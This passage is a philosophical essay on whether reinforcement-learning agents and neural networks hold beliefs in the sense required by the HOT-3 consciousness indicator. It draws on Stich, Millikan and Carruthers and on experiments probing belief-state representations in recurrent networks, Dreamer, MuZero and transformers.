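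Another mark of belief, according to Stich, is that people can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them. A sceptic about HOT-3 should not rely on this mark, because HOT-3 is meant to be evidence about whether a system is conscious. If belief required conscious access, an assessor would have to settle whether the system is conscious before applying the indicator, a difficulty that inferential promiscuity doesn't raise.

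The tiger agent takes in sounds and chooses a door, but it can't use other kinds of evidence or draw other conclusions on its own. If a zookeeper left a note saying that the tiger is on the right, a person would weigh the note against the sounds. The agent could not use the note unless an engineer had already included it among the possible observations and specified its probability in each state. Nor could the agent use its 0.97 probability for the left-hand door to conclude that the keeper is careless.

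The filter's 0.97 isn't a belief just because it comes from applying Bayes' rule, which many people regard as a model of good reasoning. Stich answered a similar argument from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as data for inference is in some sense believed. Stich agrees that inference may go that deep, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If we called all these states beliefs, we would just need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with freely.

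The sceptic can still accept that the 0.97 represents something. On Stich's account, a state represents that the tiger is on the left if it resembles the belief that the tiger is on the left in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes or some of the inferences it supports. This resemblance comes in degrees, and Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated. His distinction between these states and beliefs therefore has no sharp boundary, which matters for agents more complicated than this one.

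### Why the sceptic also needs the generality constraint

Stich's distinction does not transfer directly to artificial agents. In a person, the state that registers the mismatch between the eyes is separate from a large body of beliefs. The tiger agent has no such body of beliefs from which its 0.97 could be separate, and it does all its reasoning with its belief state. If a belief only had to be available for whatever reasoning the system can do, the 0.97 would qualify because the agent can do so little reasoning.

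So the sceptic also needs to set a minimum range of thoughts that a believer must be able to have. Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) provides one by requiring that anyone who can think that $a$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$ can also think that $a$ is $G$ and that $b$ is $F$. A courier who can think that the lift is empty and the corridor is blocked can also think that the lift is blocked and the corridor is empty. She can think this even if she has never come across a blocked lift, because she has the concepts of a lift and of being blocked and can combine them.

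Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to demand. *The generality of particular thought* considers the constraint for "some reasonable range" of things and properties, criticises two arguments for a strong version, and defends a weaker one. Even a weak version is a problem for the exact belief state. An engineer could give the delivery robot four states, one for each combination of an empty or blocked lift with an empty or blocked corridor. The list would include a blocked lift with an empty corridor even if the robot had never met one, but only because the engineer put it there. In the algorithm, that combination is state number three, with no separate parts for the lift and the corridor. If the building gains a staircase, someone has to write a longer list, because the robot can't form the new combinations itself.

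A learned latent state is harder to judge, because neither a network's architecture nor its score on the task shows whether it has learned separate, reusable representations of lifts and of blockage.

### What the reality monitor has to feed

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, explain why the theory behind HOT-3 requires a system that forms beliefs. Doerig and colleagues had objected that if a "higher-order thought" is any two-stage computation, a network with a handful of nodes could be conscious. Michel and Lau reply that the monitor must do more than sort signals. Most importantly, in their view, it must send its output to "a general belief-formation and rational decision-making system", or it would not be performing its function. The theory is therefore about agents with "general reasoning capacities", which they say current AI systems, large or small, have not achieved.

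Michel and Lau wrote this in 2021 and don't examine particular systems. Language models can now reason about almost any subject, so the denial would need a new defence to cover them. The denial is much easier to defend for MuZero, whose hidden state goes only to functions that predict rewards, values, promising moves and the next hidden state. That design gives MuZero no way to use what it represents about a chess position to infer whether its opponent is tired.

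The monitor's output might call for a general system partly because, in Michel's account, it contains a pointer, a symbol that refers to where information is stored without copying the information itself. The output means roughly "101 reflects the world as it is right now", where 101 is the address of a signal for a red dot. The belief system looks up the address and forms the belief that it is seeing a red dot. Pointers are useful to a system that has to fetch many kinds of content from many places, but they would add little to a network with a single fixed route from screen to joystick.

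Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau's 2022 book, which calls further processing of a tagged signal "only a potential consequence". So a person doesn't have to reason from every tagged signal, but there has to be a wider system that could reason from it, and a door-opening policy is not such a system.

### The argument and its opponents

The sceptic can now argue as follows:

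1. A belief is available in principle for any reasoning about what is so or what to do, provided the believer has suitable other beliefs.
2. An agent's state estimate feeds only one policy or value function.
3. A state that feeds only one policy or value function is not available for other reasoning.
4. Therefore the agent's state estimate is not a belief.

Anyone who follows Ramsey in treating beliefs as maps by which we steer will reject the first premise, because a map used for only one journey is still a map. Those who think planning is what distinguishes beliefs from other states will want to weaken the premise, so that a belief need only be available for working out what to do. They can also reject the second premise for an exact planner that calculates afresh before each action, since it can combine the same belief state with any reward function.

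Human reasoning gives another reason to doubt the first premise. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* examines two standards, Stich's inferential integration and Gendler's sensitivity to evidence, that are supposed to reserve belief for the states we express in words. It argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than they seem and non-verbal states more so, which makes them equally good candidates for belief. *Invertebrate Minds* points out that people cannot follow some supposed norms of reasoning in any realistic amount of time and mostly rely on quick heuristics. Someone can know that the bakery closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and still set out for the bakery.

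The sceptic has a good answer to this, because Stich claimed only that people's beliefs have a vast number of potential connections, not that people draw every inference open to them. The walker turns round if you remind her what day it is, but no reminder would get the tiger agent to use its 0.97 for anything except choosing a door.

The second premise is weaker. Taken literally, it is false of DreamerV3, whose latent state feeds the actor, the critic, the image decoder, the predictors of reward and continuation, and the network that computes the next state. A sceptic might reply that when the agent acts, only the engineers have a use for the decoder's images. The same is true of anything a researcher can read out of a network with a probe. If a researcher finds the position of a box in the Sokoban agent's hidden state, she gains a belief about the box and can reason with it in any way she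 likes. The agent gains no such belief, just as ordinary speakers gain no beliefs about their grammar when a linguist writes it down.

This is a fair reply about probes and decoders, but counting how many things use a state has a deeper problem. A person also has only one policy in the engineer's sense, because a single brain turns everything the person has perceived into a single stream of behaviour, yet we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. The third premise is plausible for the tiger agent because its policy is so simple, not because it has only one. A large network's single policy might use the same information in many different ways. The sceptic's argument is therefore strong against agents whose inner workings we know to be simple, but its strength against trained networks depends on experiments about what they do with the information they carry.

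### Representations that describe and direct at once

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) offers sceptics an account of what these states could be if they aren't beliefs. Millikan begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's point that a grocery list can serve as a shopping list, like a desire, or as an inventory, like a belief. She thinks that some representations do both jobs, and names them after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal.

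One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes when she has found food. The call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. It leads straight to their movement, presumably without their forming a belief about the food, recalling that they want to eat, and working out that they should go over. Millikan insists that such a signal is more primitive than a description or an instruction, rather than a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal through practical inference. She expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, as specialised forms.

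The deep recurrent Q-network fits this account well, if we treat training as playing the role that natural selection played for the hen. The network learns only the values of moves, so it never has to represent where the ball is separately from which moves are worth making as a result. A hidden state that occurs when the ball is dropping towards a corner could mean both that the ball is going there and that the paddle should move there too.

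The probability in the tiger agent with stored plans may also be a pushmi-pullyu representation, because the agent uses it only to look up an action. Millikan makes a similar point about bees. There is evidence that a bee who watches another bee's dance marks the position of the nectar on an inner map, but she says the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly there and collect the nectar. A planner that keeps its rewards separate has the same probability as the agent with stored plans but uses it as a pure description, because it still has to work out what to do.

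Dreamer's latent state is a mixed case. Much of its content comes from learning to reconstruct images, which does not in itself direct action, and during training the world model uses the state to predict the results of actions the agent never took. Millikan defines a representation's function by its history, roughly by the past effects that explain why representations of that type keep being produced. On that view, the state keeps the descriptive function it acquired in training after engineers freeze the agent, even though only the actor then uses it to choose actions. MuZero's hidden state is closer to the hen's call, because training requires it to predict only rewards, values and moves, but the search combines many of these predictions before the agent acts. So representations trained on reward are not all of one kind.

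It is also doubtful that a pushmi-pullyu representation has to be cut off from reasoning. Millikan suggests that human intentions are of this kind, since they both direct what we do and describe our future so that we can plan around it. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Friday can infer that she will miss Friday's meeting, that she needs a train ticket, and that a neighbour will have to feed the cat. She can draw inferences from her intention as freely as from any belief.

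Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what a representation means by its function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are, including beliefs. If so, calling a latent state "pushmi-pullyu" cannot help to separate it from a belief. Danón, in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, distinguishes "pure" cases from more complex ones that let an animal respond more flexibly. Flexibility seems to be what matters for the sceptic's case, and Millikan's account is most useful for describing agents that have very little of it.

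*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021) responds to radical enactivists, who want cognitive science to give up representations altogether and often cite the control of movement as a clear case of cognition without them. The article looks at how researchers study motor control with reinforcement learning algorithms, and argues that this work can be understood in terms of representations. If so, we can't assume that a reinforcement learning agent represents nothing. Stich's sceptic can accept this and still deny that the agent has beliefs, because not all representations are beliefs. For example, the visual system's record of the mismatch between the eyes is a representation, but the viewer doesn't believe it.

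### The reply from bees

Carruthers challenges the first premise most directly in *On Being Simple Minded*, where he argues that honeybees have beliefs. On his account, an animal with beliefs must have belief states that are distinct from its desire states. The belief states must have a structure that reflects what they are about, and they must interact with desires in ways that depend on this structure. Being interpretable as a believer isn't enough, and neither is having innate routines or habits learned by conditioning.

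Bees use the same piece of information for more than one purpose. A bee that has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive will fly 200 metres north if it is at the hive and wants nectar. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it will fly 200 metres south. It also uses the distance to decide whether to dance for the other bees, since bees don't dance for a source that is too far away, even if it is rich. Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that a separate module handles each of these behaviours, because there would have to be at least five modules, each repeating the same demanding calculations. He concludes that a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief are enough for a mind.

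If Carruthers is right about these uses, the nectar mark is not a pushmi-pullyu representation by Millikan's standard. She said it would be one if the bee used it only to fly to the nectar.

Carruthers also reports an experiment in which bees seem to check what other bees tell them. Researchers trained two groups of bees to visit weak sugar solutions at equal distances from the hive, one on the shore of a lake and one on a boat in the middle. When they made both solutions much stronger, both groups came home and danced. None of the bees that followed the dances flew out over the water. As the researchers moved the boat closer to the far shore, more bees were willing to go. A natural explanation is that the bees compared the message with a map of their surroundings and rejected food in the middle of a lake. Carruthers says only that people have claimed this, and he notes that other scientists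 could not directly replicate some related experiments on bees' maps.

The generality constraint might seem to count against beliefs in bees. A bee can represent where each of two possible nest sites is in relation to the hive, but it probably never represents how the sites lie in relation to each other. Carruthers answers that never having a thought is different from being unable to have it. Most people have never considered whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks, although what they believe implies that they are. Bees may have no interest in the distance between two nest sites. He admits that they may also be unable to infer it, if they don't have maps and store only separate directions to and from the hive. But he sees no reason why a creature that cannot freely combine its representations in reasoning should have no beliefs at all. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality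 constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2012) goes further and argues that every well-motivated version of the constraint supports the view that invertebrates have concepts.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues against Carruthers that bees fail the generality constraint and that he gives no convincing account of which concepts they have. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that minds made entirely of specialised modules, as in Carruthers's wider theory, cannot recombine concepts freely enough for conceptual thought. Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, tries to reduce the view that ants and bees have minds to absurdity by arguing that it implies plants have minds too.

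I would not put much weight on the plant example, at least as an objection to calling artificial agents believers, because it works only if you find its conclusion absurd.

The bee case also gives weaker support for attributing beliefs to these agents than it may seem. Carruthers excludes learned habits, so his argument doesn't cover the recurrent Q-network if it has learned only which moves lead to reward. The exact planner can use one state estimate for different goals, as a bee does, but its unstructured list of states doesn't meet his requirement for structure. Dreamer 4 is closer to the bee, because one world model serves 20 tasks and the task inputs cannot alter its predictions. Whether its representations have the right kind of structure is still an open question.

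A bee as Carruthers describes it meets the lenient reading of HOT-3, because it combines information with a goal to select an action. It does not meet the demanding reading, on which any belief can in principle help to examine any other. The lake experiment is the best evidence that bees do a little of this, but Carruthers grants that they cannot draw inferences freely among their beliefs. He also does not offer his low threshold for belief as a threshold for consciousness, and has argued elsewhere that bees are not phenomenally conscious.

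A defender of simple minds could reply that "general" in the demanding reading is ambiguous. It might mean having beliefs about many subjects, or it might mean that all of a creature's beliefs can bear on one another. In the second sense, a creature with a few hundred beliefs could have a general belief system. Bees would still fall short if they cannot work out where one landmark is relative to another. The exact filter would do better, since one observation can change every probability on its list, but it would still be unable to use the zookeeper's note.

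## Whether trained agents carry a probability distribution that drives their actions

Calling a trained network's hidden vector a belief state can mean that someone could work out the probabilities from the vector, that the vector itself has the form of a probability distribution, or that the agent acts as it does because of those probabilities. The first can be true without the other two. For example, a complete record of an agent's observations contains all the information in the belief state, but it isn't a set of probabilities, and the policy might use little of it.

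### What recurrent networks remember

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information deep recurrent Q-networks carry about the exact belief state. In one of their tasks, the T-Maze, an agent starts at one end of a corridor of length 50 or 100. It learns from its first observation whether a treasure lies up or down from the crossroads at the other end. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and -0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a harder version, 30% of moves go in a random direction, so the agent can lose track of where it is. The mazes are small enough for Bayes' rule to give the exact belief state.

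In their other task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a mountainous map and senses only a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the summit. Positions on the map are continuous, so the researchers couldn't compute the exact belief state. They approximated it with a particle filter, a set of sample positions that is densest where the agent is most likely to be. In the "varying" version, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing.

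To compare the network's hidden state $h$ with the belief state $b$, they estimated the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other:

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}\left[\log \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

Nobody knows these densities for a trained network, so a second neural network $F$ learned to tell genuine pairs, in which $h$ and $b$ come from the same history, from shuffled pairs. Whatever $F$ learns,

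$$I(h;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[F(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{F(h,b)}\right]$$

and training pushes the right-hand side as high as it will go. If the hidden state carried no information about the belief state, genuine and shuffled pairs would look alike and the bound could not rise above zero.

The information rose during training in every task, and networks with more of it tended to earn more.

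| Task | Linear correlation between information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the two mazes without random moves, no network with less than about 5 bits of information reached the maximum return. The best networks in the shorter maze had about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ for its 102 non-terminal states. Choosing the correct turn at the crossroads takes only one bit. The networks presumably kept more because they were learning values, and discounting makes the value of a step to the right depend on the distance to the treasure. Information about variables that don't affect reward fell over the same period.

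The highest correlation comes from the short maze without random moves, where an exact filter always assigns all its probability to one state. The 6.5 bits of mutual information there show that the network encodes the agent's location, but not how it would represent uncertainty. The noisy tasks are better evidence of that, and in them mutual information is still linked with return, though less strongly. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a network that computes a belief state from one that memorises its history. The belief state is a function of the history, so memorising the history would also give the highest possible score.

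Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made a stricter comparison. Their recurrent networks had to learn about a new problem in every 20-step episode, such as a coin with an unknown bias or two slot machines with unknown payouts. For machines that either pay out or don't, an ideal Bayesian agent needs to remember only how many times each has paid out and how many times it hasn't. The researchers looked for a translation from the network's internal states to the Bayesian agent's states under which matched states would give the same outputs and would still match after each new observation. Biehl and Virgo's interpretation map has the same purpose but must be exact, whereas this translation is learned and approximate.

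Across ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents, and their states translated well into the Bayesian agents' states. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks distinguish histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both leave the Bayesian agent with a count of two heads and one tail, but they may leave the network in two different states. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks often had states that matched the Bayesian ones, probably because a large random network gives each history its own state and so memorises it.

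Work on animal learning faces the same difficulty. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, modelled experiments in which mice smelled an odour and then received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no liquid came on 10% of trials, so a mouse that had waited two seconds couldn't be sure that any was coming. They trained recurrent networks with 50 units to predict future reward, a single number. The exact belief state in this task has 25 probabilities, and after training, a linear readout of the units accounted for 67% of the variance in them.

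Before training, the readout already accounted for 41%. The researchers had fitted the readout to the data, and a random network with enough units gives it many signals to combine, so a good readout can exist before the network has learned anything. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately while carrying much less information about the belief state, which suggests that good value estimates don't require anything much like a belief state.

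The way the activity changed over time was a better sign. Once 2.8 seconds have passed with no liquid, an exact filter puts all its probability on the state of waiting for the next odour. Networks that had experienced missing rewards did roughly the same. Networks that had always received the reward took longer, but they can't be compared with an exact filter here, because its update is undefined for a case that its model rules out. In every trained network the effect of an odour outlasted the effect of a reward, as it does in the exact filter, and Hennig and colleagues did not find this pattern in the untrained networks. So the networks had learned something about how to update from reward training, beyond whatever memory they started with.

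### The shape of the states in transformers

A belief state over three possibilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one possibility. Exact Bayesian updating moves the point as evidence arrives, and the points it visits often form an intricate pattern. Researchers have recently tested whether a linear readout of a transformer's activity reproduces that pattern.

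Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers to predict the signals that two simple machines send each other. An ideal observer would keep a probability distribution over each machine's possible hidden states. Linear readouts recovered both distributions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, from separate parts of the network's activity. Keeping the distributions separate saves space because, if one covers 3 possibilities and the other 6, a joint distribution takes $3 \times 6 - 1 = 17$ independent numbers, while separate ones take $2 + 5 = 7$.

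This bears on the sceptic's complaint that the delivery robot's list has no separate parts for the lift and the corridor. The transformer had separate parts for separate things without an engineer supplying them. But the separation depends on the data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the two distributions can stay separate if the machines start out uncorrelated, and find that giving the network a coarser record of the signals can undo the separation. The network also has no goals, since it only predicts the next signal.

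Evidence from ordinary language models is more mixed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) recovers the pattern from models that had no special training, and tests whether the readout captures more than the model's next-token predictions. For one of the processes it uses, no linear readout could separate the two, because the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a readout of a trained model reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 against the ideal observer's probabilities and picked the true hidden state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A readout of a control model fitted those probabilities badly but still picked the state more often than chance, so picking the right state does not by itself show that a network represents probabilities.

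### One sample instead of a distribution

Among the learned agents, Dreamer looks like the best candidate for carrying a probability distribution because it computes probabilities at every step, though only one random draw from them reaches the recurrent part of its state at the next step.

Suppose the delivery robot is looking for a woman who is equally likely to be in room A or room B. It hears sounds that indicate the correct room 80% of the time. Between sounds, she changes rooms with probability 0.1. The robot hears a sound from A, which makes the probabilities 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and then a sound from B. An exact filter carries both probabilities forward, while a robot that carries a single sampled room starts the next step as if it were certain of that room.

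| What the robot carries forward | How often | Probability of B before the second sound | Probability of B after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities | always | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| The sample "A" | 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| The sample "B" | 20% of the time | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Room B is now more likely, but the sampling robot favours A four times out of five. Averaging the answers of many such robots gives B a probability of 0.44, which is still wrong. To get the right answer, the average has to weight each sample by the probability it gave the second sound. That probability was 0.74 for robots that had sampled B and 0.26 for those that had sampled A. With those weights, the average is 0.58, the exact answer. A particle filter does this reweighting at every step.

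Dreamer makes the robot's mistake if a sample means "she is in room A", because the doubt is then lost. But if a sample means "that sound came from room A", the recurrent part can receive each sound almost intact and keep a tally, like the counter that solves the tiger problem. Training the model to reconstruct its input encourages it to encode what it has just sensed. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes the stochastic and recurrent parts together as representing a belief state, which is possible, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

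Sampling can also distort what the agent learns to do. Suppose a Dreamer-like agent faces the tiger's two doors, and its samples specify where the tiger is. In every imagined sequence, the actor would receive the tiger's position, open the other door and collect 10, so training would not teach it to listen. In the real environment, before it had heard anything, its sample would be wrong half the time.

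Dreamer's probabilities are also limited because the model assigns them to each of its variables separately. *LAMB* (2026) gives an example with a mug that is in either a cabinet or a sink. If separate variables give each location a probability of 50%, treating them as independent assigns 25% to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither. *LAMB* instead keeps several complete hypotheses. One puts the mug in the cabinet and nothing in the sink, another does the reverse, and the impossible cases get no weight.

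### Repairs

The most direct fix is to keep several hypotheses. *Structured World Belief for Reinforcement Learning in POMDP* (2021) uses ten particles, each of which represents where all the objects in a scene are, including hidden ones. The version with one particle can remember a hidden object but can't represent the different places it might be. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds particles to Dreamer's imagination. There are no real observations during imagination, so the method can't favour particles by how well they explain observations, and it scores imagined branches partly by their predicted reward. This may be a sensible way to search for good actions, but which hypotheses survive then depends on what would be good for the agent as well as on what is likely. That makes the particles less like a belief than those in an ordinary particle filter.

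Another approach makes the distribution more flexible. Many models use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a single peak. If a robot could be in either of two rooms, a Gaussian fitted to its possible positions can put the highest probability on the wall between them. In *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2022) start with a simple distribution and pass it through a series of reversible transformations, called a normalising flow, that can give it several peaks. Given the first 15 frames of someone writing a digit, their model completed the digit in several distinct ways, with less blurring between them.

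The actor in this system still takes one sampled state at a time. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) object in *The Wasserstein Believer* that such a policy is suboptimal because it uses a single sample in place of the distribution. Chen and colleagues train the actor and critic on several samples, but acknowledge that the result only approximates the true value of the belief state. Using more samples makes the training average more reliable, but it doesn't give the actor a measure of its uncertainty when it acts.

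The Wasserstein Believer gives the policy the parameters of the distribution instead of a sample from it. It learns a compact model of the environment, calculates how Bayes' rule would update beliefs in that model, and trains a separate network to imitate the update. It is named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures the difference between two distributions by the minimum amount of probability, weighted by distance, that must be moved to turn one into the other. Avalos and colleagues prove that if the learned parts are accurate enough, the resulting beliefs are suitable for learning the optimal values.

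The belief network in this system is trained only to update accurately, and reward has no direct influence on it. Of the learned systems discussed so far, it therefore comes closest to the exact planner's separation of facts from wants. But the agent needs access to the true state of the environment during training, for instance from a simulator, and most agents never have that access.

### MuZero's single vector

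MuZero carries one vector forward, with no probabilities attached and no random draw. The vector could still represent a belief state, since a vector can contain probabilities and the exact belief state also follows from the history without randomness. But MuZero is trained to predict rewards, moves and values, not the probability of being in each state, and a value is already an average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0 might mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning or losing, and the search treats the two alike.

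Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, count MuZero among the agents that use a world model only to simulate the results of actions. They argue that simulation reveals uncertainty about the present only indirectly, through differences between predicted futures, which also reflect chance events still to come. A self-driving car about to change lanes might simulate several futures in which its blind spot is empty and never check it. MuZero's model predicts only one future for each action, so it can't reveal uncertainty even in this indirect way. Any uncertainty encoded in its state vector can affect its play only through the values and moves it predicts.

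Language-model agents performed better in partly hidden text games when Kumar and colleagues gave them a hand-built belief state to consult. In a smaller experiment, *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gave a recurrent policy a running average of the evidence and a running measure of uncertainty. This policy did best when the noise was worse than in training, while a policy with a plain recurrent summary did slightly better on easy episodes. An explicit measure of uncertainty therefore seems useful mainly when conditions get harder.

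None of this settles whether MuZero has beliefs in the philosophical sense. Someone who thinks the keys are in the kitchen usually hasn't assigned that a probability, and may never have considered the other rooms. Probabilities aren't part of HOT-3 either. An agent that carries only a best guess doesn't have a belief state as engineers define it, but it might still take something to be true. However, it can't act more cautiously when it is less certain, as the tiger agent does.

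### From information to action

HOT-3 requires agency "guided by" beliefs, so it isn't enough that a researcher can find the information in the network. A readout can extract the belief state even from the untrained networks, which have not learned to use it.

Part of the causal question is easy to answer for recurrent agents, because the past can affect their next action only through the hidden state. An agent can reliably turn towards the treasure at the end of the T-Maze only because its hidden state has preserved what the sign at the start showed. The same argument applies to uncertainty in the slot-machine tasks. A machine that has paid out once in two tries has the same payout rate as one that has paid out five times in ten, but an ideal agent with time left prefers the machine it has tried less, because it has more to learn from it. A network that matches the ideal agent's earnings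 across many episodes is probably sensitive to this difference, and only its hidden state could record how often it has tried each machine.

This reasoning shows that something in the hidden state guides the action, but not that the pattern a researcher has decoded does. To find out, one has to change that pattern and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. In the T-Maze, for example, one could alter the hidden state halfway along the corridor so that it encodes "down" instead of "up", and see which way the agent turns. To test for probabilities, one would also have to change how sure the agent is. If a tiger agent's internal probability were raised from 0.85 to 0.97 with no new sound, the agent should stop listening and open the door.

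Bush and colleagues made a similar change when they rewrote their Sokoban agent's internal route, but the route was a plan, not an estimate of a hidden state. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports interventions on a language model that had learned a board game by reinforcement learning. Altering the model's internal record of the board changed its answer in the late layers, where that information comes together, but had no effect at three earlier layers. The information was perfectly readable from the earlier layers too, so its readability was a poor guide to where it affected the answer. The board was fully visible, however, so this experiment doesn't test uncertainty either.

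Ehrlich and colleagues carried out the clearest intervention on a probability distribution, using transformers. They replaced the part of the activity that encoded one machine's distribution with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule would give for the substituted belief. Blending the two beliefs produced predictions in between, which suggests that the network had learned a general relation between belief and prediction rather than just memorising cases. This kind of steering did not work well for some other processes. Where it works, the network encodes the information as a distribution and relies on it. But the network outputs only predictions, so the experiment does not show whether a distribution can guide the choices of an agent with goals.

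In language-model agents the link from internal state to action is harder to control. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, a readout could tell without error whether it had the key. The researchers then altered its activity towards the end of its reasoning:

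| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding an internal direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning | 20.8% |

Editing the text of the model's reasoning worked far better. Adding one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct changed its choice every time when its preference had been weaker than 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it had been 0.95 or stronger. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

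These results show that being able to read information from a model isn't enough to infer that the information controls its actions, but they don't show that the model ignores what it represents about the grid. The researchers intervened at a place from which they could read how decided the model was, not its estimate of its position, and Okcu and colleagues say that the model might still use the information there. A failed intervention is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network can spread its work over several places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that changing one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two together. In 171 of 185 test runs on three language models, changing both places at once made the joint effect more than ten times as visible.

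Giving an agent better information is easier than editing its activity, but it is a different test. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents that had overlooked an observation received a written description of the true state. A measure of their beliefs moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and they completed more tasks. The change in belief may have caused the improvement, or the description may have affected the measure and the agents' actions separately.

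An agent can also state a belief and act against it. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models puzzles such as finding an object under one of four cups, and had them write down the remaining possibilities before each action. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possible answers, it still committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle. The researchers then trained the models with rewards for continuing to look while the exact belief state left several answers open, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The training mainly taught the models to act on their written beliefs, which did not become consistently more accurate.

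## Whether agents represent only what their reward makes relevant

Suppose a lamp hangs in the corridor that the delivery robot uses, and the lamp makes no difference to any delivery. A courier who walks there every day may well believe that the lamp flickers, although she has no use for the fact. We usually take beliefs to be about the world regardless of what the believer wants, so they can include useless facts like this one. If the trained robot doesn't represent the lamp because doing so earns no reward, the sceptic has another reason to say that the robot's state is only an estimate tied to one task. This is less of a problem for Ramsey's followers, since a map that leaves out lamps can still guide the robot. It is more of a problem for those who take planning to be the mark of belief. They want an agent's representation of facts to be separate from its rewards, and that separation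 is harder to find when reward has determined which facts the model includes.

### Models that only have to get values right

The theory of value equivalence describes how much a model can leave out, or get wrong, and still be good enough for planning. It relies on the Bellman operator, which takes any function $v$ that gives each state a number and computes a new number for each state by looking one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

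$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting function converges to $v_\pi$, the true values of the states under that policy.

A learned model has its own version of the operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

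$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the set that meets this condition. If $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain every policy and every function, the only model that can remain is a perfect description of the environment. Grimm and colleagues also show that, for a finite environment with known rewards, $m$ policies and $k$ functions leave models with at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ free numbers, provided that no policy or function can be reproduced by combining others in its set. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities start with 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200, and four policies and ten functions leave none.

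In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the researchers reduce the requirement to the values of policies. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

This set can contain many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. Planning with any of them still produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

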